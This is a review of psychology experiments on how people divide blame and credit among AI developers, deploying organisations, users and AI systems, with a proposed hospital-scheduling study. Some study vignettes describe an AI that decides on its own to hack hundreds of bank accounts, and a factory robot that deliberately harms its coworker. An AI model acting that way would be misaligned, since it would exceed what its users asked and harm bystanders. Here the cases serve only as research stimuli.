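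The size of the change depends on how much more often harm follows carelessness than care. If harm occurred 30% of the time when developers ignored the warning and 25% of the time when they didn't, the chance that the developer ignored it would rise only from 20% to about 23%. A helpful side effect might not change that chance, which would stay at 20% if careless and careful developers were equally likely to shorten patients' waits by accident. People can therefore reasonably learn more about a developer's care from a harmful side effect than from a helpful one. But if the warnings of both were equally clear, this wouldn't justify saying that the developer knew about one and not the other.

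Nobes and colleagues suggest that updating of this kind may explain why people see more negligence behind worse outcomes. Kneer and Skoczeń argue that the effect is a bias, because it is much weaker when people see both endings and can consider whether the outcome should matter. In earlier research they cite, most people who compared a lucky agent with an unlucky one judged them alike. But these comparisons can't entirely rule out that people who see only one ending are making a reasonable inference. They learn something about how dangerous the river was from reading that it flooded, while people who read both endings know that the river and the precautions were the same in each, and so have no reason to infer a difference.

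### Do risk reports raise or lower blame?

Some AI developers publish test results and lists of known risks when they release a system. If harm follows, critics can cite these documents as evidence that the developer foresaw it, while the developer can cite them as evidence that it took care.

If a company's report mentions the harm, the company can't claim that nobody knew. People may then ask why it went ahead rather than whether it should have known, and more of them may call the harm intentional. Malle and colleagues add that knowing about a risk can create a duty to take special care. A hospital software company that published a warning about longer waits and did nothing further would therefore be hard to defend. Even a report that found no problem can increase blame if it shows critics that the company left out an obvious check.

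*They should have known better* describes experiments about a driver who has an accident. It reports that people often assume carelessness when a story doesn't mention how careful the person was. Evidence of care could correct that assumption.

To extend the earlier example, suppose there are 1,000 developers in the same proportions, so harm follows in 100 cases where the developer ignored the warning and 80 where it acted on it. Suppose also that 30% of those who ignored the warning publish a detailed safety report, compared with 90% of those who acted on it. Of the 102 harmful products with a report, 30 (about 29%) come from developers who ignored the warning. Of the 78 without one, 70 (about 90%) do. Publishing a report would therefore be good evidence of care. But if every developer published an equally convincing report, the chance that the developer of a harmful product had ignored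 the warning would return to 56%.

A report can also record how likely the harm seemed before anything went wrong. Kneer and Skoczeń tested three ways to reduce the influence of the outcome. It helped somewhat to have participants estimate the probability of harm before learning what happened, or consider how events might have turned out differently. It helped most to have an expert state what the probability had been beforehand. This would work whether people are biased or reasoning sensibly, since they would no longer need to guess the risk from the outcome.

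People may find a developer's own estimate less convincing than an independent expert's, because they may suspect the developer of understating the risk to release its product. An estimate published by an outside tester before release would be closer to what Kneer and Skoczeń tested. But their participants judged a farmer and a speeding driver, not an AI company, and the experiments didn't compare companies that published their risks with companies that didn't. Based on the evidence above, a report seems most likely to reduce blame if it gives a credible estimate of the risk and describes what the developer did about it, and most likely to increase blame if it shows that the developer knew about a serious risk and ignored it.

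A report showing that a developer expected a helpful side effect is less likely to earn the developer much credit. Knobe's chairman knew that he would help the environment, and people gave him little praise for it. Even if a report proved that the company expected village patients to wait less, the company would probably need to show that it wanted to help those patients as well as save money.

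## Blame and credit for the makers of AI

Most research on blame for AI covers only harm. For example, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examines what people see as the cause of a harmful outcome involving AI. Such experiments can't show whether people would credit the same developer for a helpful outcome.

Several experiments compare harmful with helpful outcomes, but participants usually judge a company that uses an algorithm, a person who publishes AI-written text, a driver, or the machine itself, rather than the developer. In many of the stories, the person or machine was trying to achieve the helpful outcome, so it isn't a side effect.

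### Companies with biased hiring software

Amazon once developed an algorithm to screen job applications, but it turned out to penalise women, for example by marking down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the algorithm and said it had never used it. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies of similar cases, one of which included a helpful outcome.

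In that study, 211 Americans judged two technology companies. Some read that both companies hired a smaller share of women than 95% of the industry, and others that both hired a larger share. Audits had traced this to applicant ratings, which were systematically lower (or higher) for women than for men. An algorithm gave the ratings at one company, and a human recruiter gave them at the other.

Participants judged the companies, not whoever built the algorithm. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that each company deserved blame, deserved punishment and made them angry, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a negative score. A positive score combined ratings for praise, reward and how happy participants were with the company's decisions.

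| Version of the story | Score | Company with the algorithm | Company with the recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women get lower ratings | Negative | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| Women get lower ratings | Positive | 14.4 | 14.5 |
| Women get higher ratings | Positive | 41.9 | 50.8 |
| Women get higher ratings | Negative | 28.2 | 20.2 |

Using an algorithm lowered the negative score for discrimination by about 5 points and the positive score for hiring more women by about 9. It also raised the negative score in the helpful version by 8 points, which the researchers hadn't expected.

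Subtracting the smaller score from the larger in each version gives a rough measure of net blame or credit. Net blame was 45 points for the company with the recruiter and 40 for the one with the algorithm. Net credit was 31 points with the recruiter and 14 with the algorithm. Using the algorithm therefore reduced net blame by only about a ninth but net credit by more than half. This calculation assumes that a point of blame equals a point of praise, and the researchers didn't report a test of whether credit fell by more than blame.

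The helpful version is also a poor match for the harmful one, because some readers may think it unfair to men that women systematically get higher ratings. On average, readers of the helpful version rated their agreement that the hiring decisions were moral at only 50 out of 100, and their agreement that they were immoral at 31. The higher scores for blame than for praise are therefore weak evidence of a blame-praise asymmetry. Comparing the algorithm with the recruiter is safer, because both companies had the same outcome.

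The stories don't include what either company knew before the audits. Many readers probably assumed that the company with the algorithm hadn't foreseen the effect, but some may have thought it knew, or could have found out with a simple check. The results therefore can't be assigned to one kind of side effect.

### Prejudice and the people behind the software

Bigman and colleagues think people react less strongly to discrimination by an algorithm because they see it as less prejudiced than a person. In a study with 770 participants, agreement that the discriminator was prejudiced averaged 59 out of 100 for an algorithm and 75 for a recruiter. Outrage at the discrimination averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the recruiter. Once the researchers accounted for perceived prejudice, the difference in outrage disappeared.

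Participants also rated whether the discriminator "intended not to hire women", with averages of 54 for the algorithm and 75 for the recruiter. They were less willing to call the algorithm's discrimination intentional, but they didn't dismiss the idea. The study had no version with a helpful side effect, so it doesn't show whether the side-effect effect occurs for algorithms.

People who are less outraged at the discrimination aren't necessarily less outraged at the company. In another study, 458 people answered questions about the company twice, first after learning how it screened applicants and again after learning that the screening discriminated against women.

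| Outrage at the company (0–100) | Algorithm | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| After learning of the discrimination | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| Increase | 40.9 | 48.7 |

The discrimination increased people's outrage less when an algorithm was responsible, but they were already angrier at the company for using one. Afterward, they were about equally outraged at both companies, and the remaining 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. A company therefore can't count on its algorithm to protect it from public anger. The researchers suggest that asking about outrage beforehand may have drawn attention to people's dislike of automated hiring.

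The company is the deployer in both of these comparisons. Only one of the eight studies includes any information about a separate developer. Its 783 participants imagined that Amazon's hiring process had discriminated against women. Some read that a man named Mr Davie was to blame, and the rest read that a program called CompNet was. Of those who read about CompNet, some learned nothing about its developer, some learned that it was a firm known for treating women badly, and some learned that it was a firm that had female founders and paid men and women equally.

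| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice (1–7) | Outrage (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Davie | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| CompNet, from a sexist firm | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| CompNet, no information about the firm | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| CompNet, from an egalitarian firm | 3.79 | 4.96 |

When the developer had a sexist reputation, people were as outraged by the program as by a prejudiced man. Their outrage was almost a point lower when the developer had an egalitarian reputation, although the program did the same thing. People may suspect that sexist programmers build their views into their software. The researchers acknowledge that people may also just dislike everything connected with such a firm.

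A developer's reputation can therefore affect how people react to harm that the developer may not have foreseen. But participants rated the program's behaviour, not the firm, so the study doesn't show that they would blame an egalitarian developer less. They might even blame it more for failing to live up to its reputation. Bigman and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that unethical behaviour by a socially responsible company can cause more outrage.

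People also have no settled view of how software comes to discriminate. When the researchers asked 183 people how a biased screening algorithm had been trained, participants agreed about equally with three explanations: that it copied earlier decisions, that it reflected its programmers' beliefs, and that it made its own independent decisions. The employer's managers may be at fault if the algorithm copied earlier decisions, but the developer is at fault if it reflected the programmers' beliefs. A developer could therefore face quite different amounts of blame for the same harm, depending on which explanation the public hears first.

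In another study, of 155 technology workers in Norway, outrage averaged 6.16 out of 7 for an algorithm and 6.60 for a person. The gap was widest among those who said they knew most about AI, so unfamiliarity with the technology doesn't seem to explain the effect. In the final study, 225 men rated their agreement that a company was liable for intentional discrimination. Agreement averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had rated the applicants and 67 when a recruiter had. Participants had read that this kind of claim requires proof of intentional prejudice, so the result doesn't extend to negligence, which requires no such proof.

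### Describing an AI as a person

In October 2018, Christie's sold a portrait made with an AI image generator for $432,500. The seller, a Parisian art collective called Obvious, kept all the money. Obvious appears to have adapted code that a 19-year-old programmer, Robbie Barrat, had put online. Publicity for the sale hardly mentioned Barrat or the researchers who had invented the underlying technique, and often described the AI as the creator.

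Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, based two experiments on this sale. In their story, a "technologist" creates the learning algorithm, a "crowd" supplies the pictures it learns from, an "artist" trains it, and a "curator" chooses the final picture and takes it to auction. The picture either sells at a prestigious auction house or turns out to violate copyright and incurs a fine. Participants rated how responsible each party was, including the AI.

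Of the people in these experiments, the technologist is most like an AI developer. The artist and curator aim for a sale, but for someone who only wrote the algorithm, both the sale and the fine may be side effects, as the sale of the portrait was for Barrat. The experiments varied the outcome and how the AI was described, but not what the technologist knew, so they don't separate foreseen from unforeseen side effects.

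In the first experiment, people who saw the AI as more human-like held it more responsible. Their average rating was 4.75, compared with 3.03 among those who saw it as less human-like. The people who saw it as more human-like also held the technologist and the crowd more responsible, and did not hold the artist less responsible.

The second experiment tested whether language alone could change these judgments. Some participants read a description of the AI as a tool that the artist used, and others read a description of it as an AI artist that acted by itself. Participants who read about the AI artist gave the AI and the technologist more responsibility and the human artist less. When they divided about $400,000 in proceeds or fines among the humans, they also gave a larger share to the technologist and a smaller one to the artist.

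The technologist's responsibility also depended on the outcome, but the researchers found no sign that the effect of the description differed between a sale and a fine. Describing an AI as a person therefore seems to increase both the credit and the blame its maker receives. One possible reason is that an artist who only sets an independent machine to work seems to contribute less, so the person who made the machine possible seems more important.

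The AI artist both acted more independently and sounded more human, so Epstein and colleagues can't say which difference between the two descriptions mattered. Under either description, participants gave the technologist less responsibility than the artist or curator, and only the crowd received less.

One of the hiring studies also varied how human the AI seemed, with a different result. Some of its 737 participants read that the algorithm developed its own tastes and formed opinions like a person, while others read that it was a tool for making calculations. Participants rated the human-like version as more prejudiced (60 against 46 out of 100), but their outrage at the discrimination was almost the same (52 in both cases). The two results are compatible because a human-like description may change how people divide responsibility without making them angrier about what happened.

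If the art result extends to other products, a company that advertises its scheduling software as a thinking colleague could get more of the credit when hospital waits get shorter and more of the blame when they get longer, and the hospital would get less of both. But art may be a special case, because people care unusually strongly about who created a picture.

### People who publish AI-written text

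A user who gets help from an AI might share the credit with its developer but keep the blame. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested how much credit and blame the user gets, with 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore, but did not ask about the developer.

In the story, Robin produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Robin either writes the post without AI, uses a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or uses a personalised model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post turns out to be full of either helpful information or harmful disinformation. Participants who read about the helpful post rated Robin's credit from 0 to 100, and those who read about the harmful one rated Robin's blame on the same scale.

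The harm is an unforeseen but foreseeable side effect, since a careful reading might have revealed the disinformation. The benefit, however, was probably part of Robin's goal, because anyone who publishes a blog post presumably hopes it will be useful. Even so, in every country and condition, people gave more blame for the harmful post than credit for the helpful one. The researchers caution that this comparison is questionable because blame and credit were measured on separate scales.

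The effect of using AI is easier to interpret because it involves comparing credit with credit and blame with blame. The table shows how much Robin's average rating changed when Robin used AI for the post instead of writing it without AI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
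|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

The table leaves out Singapore because a programming error spoiled the versions without AI there. In the other three countries, Robin received 12 to 25 fewer points of credit when using a standard model, but did not reliably receive less blame. In the United Kingdom, Robin received more blame, and the researchers can't explain why.

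A personalised model restored most of the lost credit. Robin received 14 to 18 points more credit with it than with the standard model in the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore. In China the increase was only 5 points, too small to be sure it was real. Some participants explained that the text drew on Robin's earlier work. By contrast, one American said that a standard model "did all of the work", which fits the view that people must make an effort to earn credit.

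If people think the model did the work, they may give the credit that Robin lost to the model's developer, to the model itself, to the people whose writing it learned from, or to nobody. A personalised model could reduce the developer's credit, since people would attribute more of the result to the user. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because participants rated only Robin.

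### An AI that warns a driver

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked about both a user and an AI system, but again not about the developer. In their main study, 746 people read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching from the right. The driver's car has an AI assistant that warns by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant is either on or off, and the driver either avoids a crash or doesn't.

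Participants rated how much they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100. When the assistant was on, its rating was 86 points higher if the driver avoided the crash than if the cars collided. The driver's rating differed by only 3 points. People held the assistant much less responsible than the driver for a crash, but about as responsible as the driver for avoiding one. Ratings of blame and praise followed the same pattern, so the assistant got more credit than blame.

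This reverses the usual blame-praise asymmetry, but the two outcomes are not comparable side effects. The assistant's purpose is to prevent crashes. If the cars collide despite a warning, the assistant may have worked as intended and the driver may have failed to react in time, which leaves little reason to blame the assistant. A more comparable harm would be a crash that the assistant caused, for example by startling the driver with a false alarm.

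Another weakness of the comparison between outcomes is that the researchers did not randomly assign participants to read about the crash or the avoided crash. They tested the crash with one group and the avoided crash with another in a later stage. Differences between the groups could have contributed to the result, although they are unlikely to explain a gap of 86 points.

Longin and colleagues compare their finding with earlier research in which people thought human advisers had more control over good outcomes than bad ones, and were therefore more responsible for the good ones. If people judge the makers of advisory software the same way, those developers might get more credit than blame, unlike Knobe's chairman. However, Longin and colleagues did not ask their participants about the developers.

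People held a driver helped by the assistant less responsible than a driver whose assistant was off, by 28 points for a crash and by 43 points for avoiding one. The 15-point difference between these reductions may be due to chance, but it resembles the results for Robin and for the company with the hiring algorithm. In all three cases, the people or companies using AI seem to have lost more credit than blame.

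Participants divided responsibility in this way even though they described the assistant as a tool. In a follow-up study, 194 people read about a crash in a car with a warning system that did not use AI. When the system was on, the driver's responsibility rating fell by only 17 points and the system's changed by only 14. Neither change was significant in the researchers' main analysis. So the label "AI" may matter in itself, and a developer who uses it to sell a simple product could change how people judge both the product and its users.

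### The side-effect effect in robots

The experiments on Robin and the driver measure credit, blame or responsibility, not whether someone caused a side effect intentionally. In *You Did That on Purpose!*, Kegel and Ghanem (2024) examined that question for robots. They compared a human with a humanoid robot, which has a roughly human shape but is clearly a machine, and an android, which closely resembles a person.

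People showed the side-effect effect when judging the human and the android, but not when judging the humanoid. Kegel and Ghanem conclude that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like. However, finding the effect for only one of the robots doesn't prove that it was reliably stronger for the android. To show that, a study would have to directly compare the size of the effect for the two robots.

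The researchers also found that existing explanations of the effect couldn't account for the answers about the android. People may apply the word "intentionally" to an android for reasons that don't apply to a human. For example, its appearance might lead them to answer as they would for a person, even if they don't believe it wants anything.

Participants judged the decision-maker, not its manufacturer, so these results give no direct evidence about developers. People could call a robot's side effect intentional and still think its manufacturer did not foresee it. They could also deny that a clearly mechanical robot intends anything and assume that its manufacturer planned the behaviour. A hospital scheduling model has no face or body, so it is even less like an android than the humanoid was, and people may attribute intention to the company behind it instead.

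### Testing AI developers directly

None of these experiments puts an AI developer in the position of Knobe's chairman or varies whether the developer could have discovered the side effect.

Seven experiments from 2026, with 2,499 participants in total, used a story closer to a developer's position. An inventor makes a creature that either drowns a dog or saves one while she is away. The experiments covered blame, praise, ownership and control. Unlike the chairman, who approved his program, the inventor doesn't approve what the creature does. But her absence doesn't settle whether she should have foreseen it, so the story could fit either kind of unforeseen side effect.

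It is also closer to *Frankenstein* than to the launch of an AI product. A creature that wanders off and drowns a dog seems to have a will of its own, which gives readers someone other than the inventor to blame. AI developers are usually companies, with staff who could have run tests and customers who decide how to use the product. The side effects of their systems may also be hard to see. Someone watching one patient wait at a hospital wouldn't know that patients from the villages were waiting longer on average. People may therefore judge a software company differently from the inventor.

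The hospital scheduling case could provide a more realistic test. Its six versions vary what the company knew and whether the waits grew or shrank, and each participant would read one version. As in the ACME story, no one in the case would say they don't care about the side effect.

All participants would rate whether the company changed the waits intentionally, whether it knew, and whether it should have known. They would then rate both blame and praise, as in the hiring study, so they could blame the company for carelessness and still give it some credit for a good result. They would answer the same questions about the hospital, the clerk and the model.

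A seventh version in which waits stay the same would provide a baseline. Researchers could then measure how much blame rises when waits get longer and how much praise rises when they get shorter. They would also need a separate group to rate how bad or good each change is, and might have to match a loss of twenty minutes with a gain of thirty so that the harm and benefit are rated as equally large.

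Finally, the researchers could repeat all seven versions with a consulting firm that gives the hospital a written rule instead of an AI model for double-booking patients. The outcomes and the firm's knowledge would stay the same, so any difference in the ratings would come from the use of AI.

| Comparison | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Intention ratings for longer and shorter waits that the company foresaw | Whether the side-effect effect occurs for AI developers |
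| Blame for longer waits at each level of knowledge | How far ignorance excuses a developer, and whether it must also have taken care |
| Praise for shorter waits at each level of knowledge | Whether developers get credit for lucky accidents |
| Ratings of the AI developer and the consulting firm | Whether people judge the makers of AI differently from other firms |
| Ratings of the developer, hospital, clerk and model | Whether credit that the hospital loses by using AI goes to the developer |

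The experiment would need many participants, because its main question is whether the gap between blame and praise changes with what the developer knew. That means comparing two differences, each of which involves two groups. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.3 standard deviations, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of people needed for each version is then about:

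n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 348

In this formula, 4 is the number of groups in the comparison, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and 0.84 to the 80% chance. In the hiring study, ratings of the companies had a standard deviation of about 28 points, so a change of 0.3 standard deviations would be about 8 points out of 100. With 350 people for each version, the seven AI versions would need 2,450 participants. Adding the consulting firm would double that to 4,900, and testing whether the change in the gap differs for AI would roughly double the number again.

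## How blame is shared among developer, user and machine, and what this does to public accountability

When an AI system harms someone, people can blame its developer, the organisation that deployed it, the person using it or the system itself. To study how people assign this blame, researchers add a party to a story, or change what one of them did, and check which parties' blame ratings change. These experiments cover only harm. Most also don't tell readers what the developer knew, but one set from March 2026 does.

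### The developer of an AI that hacks a bank

Carro and Lagnado wrote a story in which Henry Brown, an ordinary user, asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides on its own that the best way is to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Fifty people from the United Kingdom and the United States rated how much they blamed Henry and the AI, on separate scales from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the AI 78 and Henry 45.

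In another experiment, with about 160 people, the researchers varied how much the AI decided. When Henry told it to hack the bank, he received 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When he only asked for money and the AI chose the method, Henry received 50 and the AI 74. The ratings hardly changed when the AI also set its own goal, having come to see money as a route to influence: Henry received 49 and the AI 73. Blame seems to shift toward the machine once it chooses the harmful method, and more independence seems to have little further effect.

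The researchers then added the AI's developer and tested two versions on 159 people. In one, the developer knows from security tests that the AI can identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them. The developer releases it anyway to beat competitors, and Henry orders it to hack the bank. The harm is therefore a side effect the developer foresaw. In the other version, the developer skips tests that experts say could have revealed the problem. Henry asks only for money, then goes shopping and leaves the AI unsupervised. Here the developer did not foresee the harm but could have.

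| Average rating (0–100) | Developer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer knew the risk, user ordered the hack** | | | |
| Caused the harm | 78 | 86 | 54 |
| Deserves blame | 78 | 88 | 49 |
| Could foresee it | 81 | 71 | 53 |
| **Developer skipped tests, user only asked for money** | | | |
| Caused the harm | 82 | 38 | 73 |
| Deserves blame | 82 | 36 | 68 |
| Could foresee it | 62 | 25 | 61 |

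Participants thought the developer who skipped the tests had caused the losses at least as much as the AI that carried out the theft, and they blamed the developer more. They did so even though the developer acted long before the hack and people usually see whoever acts closest to a harm as its main cause.

Participants thought the harm was much less foreseeable to the developer who had skipped the tests than to the one who had seen the results, but they blamed the two about equally. This fits the path model, in which people blame a careless agent for what it should have found out. The comparison isn't clean, though, because Henry also behaved differently in the two versions, and his order to hack the bank may have drawn some blame away from the developer who knew the risk. Neither version involved harm that the developer could not have foreseen.

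### Does the developer take blame from the others?

The story in the earlier experiment had no developer. If Henry had ordered the hack, he received about 87 points of blame in both experiments. If he had only asked for money, his blame fell from 50 in the earlier experiment to 36 in this one, even though the new story also made him look careless for leaving the AI alone. The AI's blame fell from 74 to 68, which could easily be chance.

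Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans, but their evidence is weak. The drop in Henry's ratings only just reached statistical significance, and a direct test didn't show that they had fallen by more than the AI's. In another experiment, they added no human but described the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. Henry's blame fell even further, to 28. Any extra culprit, human or not, may make a user with an innocent request seem less important.

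Participants' answers to another question suggest why. They rated how likely the losses would have been without Henry, and the average rose from 41 to 57 when the story included a careless developer. They may have reasoned that an AI this dangerous would eventually have caused the losses in response to someone else's request.

Most of the developer's blame added to the total rather than being taken from the other parties. Total blame rose from about 124 points, shared by Henry and the AI, to 187 when the developer was included. People who rate each party separately can blame an added party heavily without reducing the others' blame by the same amount.

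### What raises or lowers the developer's blame

Developers were also judged most harshly in three experiments in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, 2022), which had 276, 186 and 151 participants, all in the United States. The experiments used a story about Lucy, who maintains machines at a car-parts factory, and George, an intelligent robot. In each experiment, George causes harm either deliberately, because he has learned that he works faster without Lucy, or through a malfunction. Participants rated George, the team that developed him and the company that put him to work. The table gives average scores from 1 to 7, combining blame, moral condemnation and deserved punishment.

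| What George did | Developers | Company | George |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed Lucy deliberately | 6.13 | 5.33 | 4.35 |
| Killed Lucy through a malfunction | 5.94 | 5.52 | 2.93 |
| Cut Lucy's finger deliberately | 5.39 | 4.80 | 4.30 |
| Cut Lucy's fingers through a malfunction | 4.86 | 4.32 | 2.00 |
| Cost the company a fifth of its quarterly profit deliberately | 5.46 | 4.57 | 3.57 |
| Cost the company a fifth of its quarterly profit through a malfunction | 4.56 | 3.98 | 2.37 |

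When Lucy died, people blamed the developers about equally whether the robot, George, had meant to kill her or had malfunctioned. When the harm was less serious, they blamed the developers more if George had acted deliberately. This may seem surprising, because a robot's deliberate attack on its colleagues seems harder to foresee than a malfunction. Perhaps people think that nobody should build a machine capable of planning such an attack. But the stories left out what the developers knew or tested, so readers had to make their own assumptions.

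The kind of harm also affects who gets the blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,153 people in total. In the second, an AI system at a hospital decides that a woman with heart attack symptoms isn't a critical case. She waits eight hours and then either sees a doctor, who prescribes medication, or has a heart attack and dies. The AI gives no reason for its decision, a neutral reason (she has no pre-existing conditions) or a discriminatory one (she is a woman). The third experiment used similar stories, some about race and kidney failure.

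Lima and colleagues use "user" to mean the hospital that deployed the AI, not a patient or a member of staff. The table shows how much of the variation in blame the AI's explanation and the patient's death each accounted for, after the researchers set aside the other factors. Each cell gives the figure from the second experiment (406 people), then the figure from the third (538 people).

| Party | AI's explanation | Patient's death |
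|---|---|---|
| Developer | 6%, 7% | 2%, 3% |
| Hospital | 2%, 1% | 7%, 8% |
| AI | 2%, 0% | 2%, 4% |

Blame for the developer rose mainly when the AI's reason was discriminatory, and blame for the hospital rose mainly when the patient died. A neutral explanation made little difference compared with none. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. The developer decides how the system reaches its decisions, while the hospital decides where to use it and so how much damage a mistake can do. In the scheduling case, people might then blame the software company for unfairly making village patients wait longer, and the hospital if one of those patients became seriously ill while waiting.

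Discrimination may also count against developers because an AI that cites a patient's sex leads readers to think that somebody wrote a rule about sex, and that the developer therefore knew about it. In the third experiment, the researchers told some participants that the AI had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how much control people thought the developer had and had no clear effect on blame. A developer who says "the model learned this by itself" may therefore struggle to convince the public that it didn't foresee the result.

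Using a machine instead of a person may also move blame towards whoever prepared it for the job. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado asked 298 people about a patient who harms herself a few hours after talking to a therapist. The therapist is either an AI or a human helpline worker, and shows high, medium or low empathy. Participants also rated the clinician who recommended the service and Alex, who founded the company that develops the AI in the AI version and trains the helpline's staff in the human version.

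When the human therapist showed little empathy, people blamed him much more than Alex or the clinician. When the AI therapist behaved the same way, there was no clear difference in blame between the AI and Alex. One participant wrote that the founder "should have trained the software better before playing with people's lives". People may see a developer as more closely connected to an AI's behavior than a trainer is to an employee's, because an employee can ignore the training. However, the researchers don't report a direct comparison of blame for Alex as developer and as trainer, and it is unclear from the story what Alex knew about the therapist's faults in either role.

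### Why studies disagree about the machine

In the bank story, the AI received 74 points of blame out of 100. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), participants gave AI systems an average of only 8% of the responsibility. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers asked. Joo's 180 participants read about incidents based on real ones, such as photo software that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and divided 100% of the responsibility among four parties. They gave the programmer 40%, the company 35%, the government 17% and the AI the remaining 8%. Under this rule, a larger share for the AI leaves less for the others, whereas separate scales let people blame every party heavily.

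The choice of scale also affects whether blaming the machine seems to reduce blame for its makers. In an experiment with 163 people, Joo gave some of them a human-like description of an AI that, for example, decided which medical workers got vaccines first. The description presented the AI as a tall 30-year-old called Tay who liked hiking and had a dog. On separate scales from 1 to 7, this raised the AI's blame from 2.36 to 3.03. Blame for the programmer and the company didn't fall, and the slight rise in both ratings could be due to chance.

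Joo then had 101 people divide 100% of the responsibility for an AI that showed a small child violent videos. Giving the AI a name and a fun-loving personality raised its share from 6% to 10%, while the company's share fell from 29% to 23%. Because the shares had to total 100%, any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. The fall in the company's share is also uncertain, because Joo used a one-sided test, which can detect a change in only one direction. On the usual two-sided test, a change this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The programmer's share rose from 23% to 25%, and the combined share of the programmer and the company, which both helped to build the AI, fell only from 52% to 49%.

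Studies also differ in whom they compare with the machine. In the bank story, the AI received more blame than Henry, but it had also done something worse. To separate the effect of who acted from the effect of what they did, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked Henry for money and he decided to hack the bank. Henry received 94 points of blame for the hack, compared with 74 for the AI in the original story. The AI received 26 points for the vague request, compared with 50 for Henry. People blamed the machine less than a human in the same role.

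*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) put a human employee, a company and a robot that makes its own decisions in the same role. Its 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater as a side effect. In some versions Jarvis knows about the pollution and in others he doesn't, but participants weren't told whether he could have found out. Jarvis's knowledge accounted for about 19% of the variation in how wrong people thought the act was, and whether anyone fell ill accounted for about 2%. The kind of agent made no clear difference to how wrong the act seemed, but people blamed the robot less than the human or the company, according to Carro and Lagnado's summary of the experiment. Participants did not rate the robot's maker, so they may have held the maker responsible for the rest or thought that nobody was.

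Research on cars has found the opposite. Qiao and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers. Qiao's own participants blamed the AI therapist and the human therapist about equally. These results may differ because people expect different things of different machines. Earlier research has found that people blame an agent more for a bad result when they expected more of its abilities. They may expect an automated car to drive better than a person, but not expect a farm robot to understand the dangers of fertiliser. Nobody has tested whether this explains the conflicting results.

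### When a human shares control

Awad also worked on research into cars that a human and a machine drive together, which had a quite different outcome. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, used stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver, and either could be a human or a machine.

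If the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into a pedestrian, people put most of the blame on the backup, whether it was a human or a machine. But if the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, people blamed the human more than the machine. In the first two studies, with 786 and 382 people, participants rated the human about 17 points higher on a 100-point scale combining blame and causal responsibility. The gap was less than 3 points in the largest study, which had 2,000 participants, so the early results may exaggerate it.

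These ratings are relevant to developers because the "machine" score combined answers about the car and the company that designed it. In the second study, this score was 76 when the car drove itself, 60 when a human was supposed to supervise it and 49 when the human was the main driver. Sharing control with a person who also made a mistake therefore seems to reduce blame for the machine and its maker.

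That looks like the reverse of the bank story, where the developer's presence reduced blame for the user. But the human driver had failed to prevent a death, while Henry had only asked for money. When Henry ordered the hack, adding a developer did not reduce his blame. A user's presence may reduce blame for the developer only if the user has clearly done something wrong.

### The algorithm as scapegoat

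In 2020, more than 1,300 resident physicians at Stanford's medical centre learned that only seven of them would be among the first to receive a COVID-19 vaccine. Some administrators and people working from home were ahead of them. The hospital's leaders apologised and attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms". At least 100 of the doctors protested, some chanting "Algorithm sucks."

Joo uses this episode to raise the worry that institutions will make scapegoats of their machines. Joo argues that because outsiders, and sometimes even insiders, can't easily trace how an AI system reached a decision, people in charge can blame the system for the harm. The machine is a convenient target because it doesn't object to an unfair accusation and accusing it carries no risk. If the public accepts it as the culprit, nobody has to explain who chose the system, tested it or ignored the warnings.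 Joo adds that this is easier when the AI is human-like, because people are more willing to blame something that seems to have a mind.

The argument holds only if people blame the institution less when they blame the machine more, and there is little evidence that they do. Joo found that participants blamed the company less only when they had to divide a fixed amount of blame. In Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's story about a fatal accident, blame for the robot and blame for its developers were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). In their story about lost profits, people who blamed the robot more also tended to blame its developers more (a correlation of 0.29).

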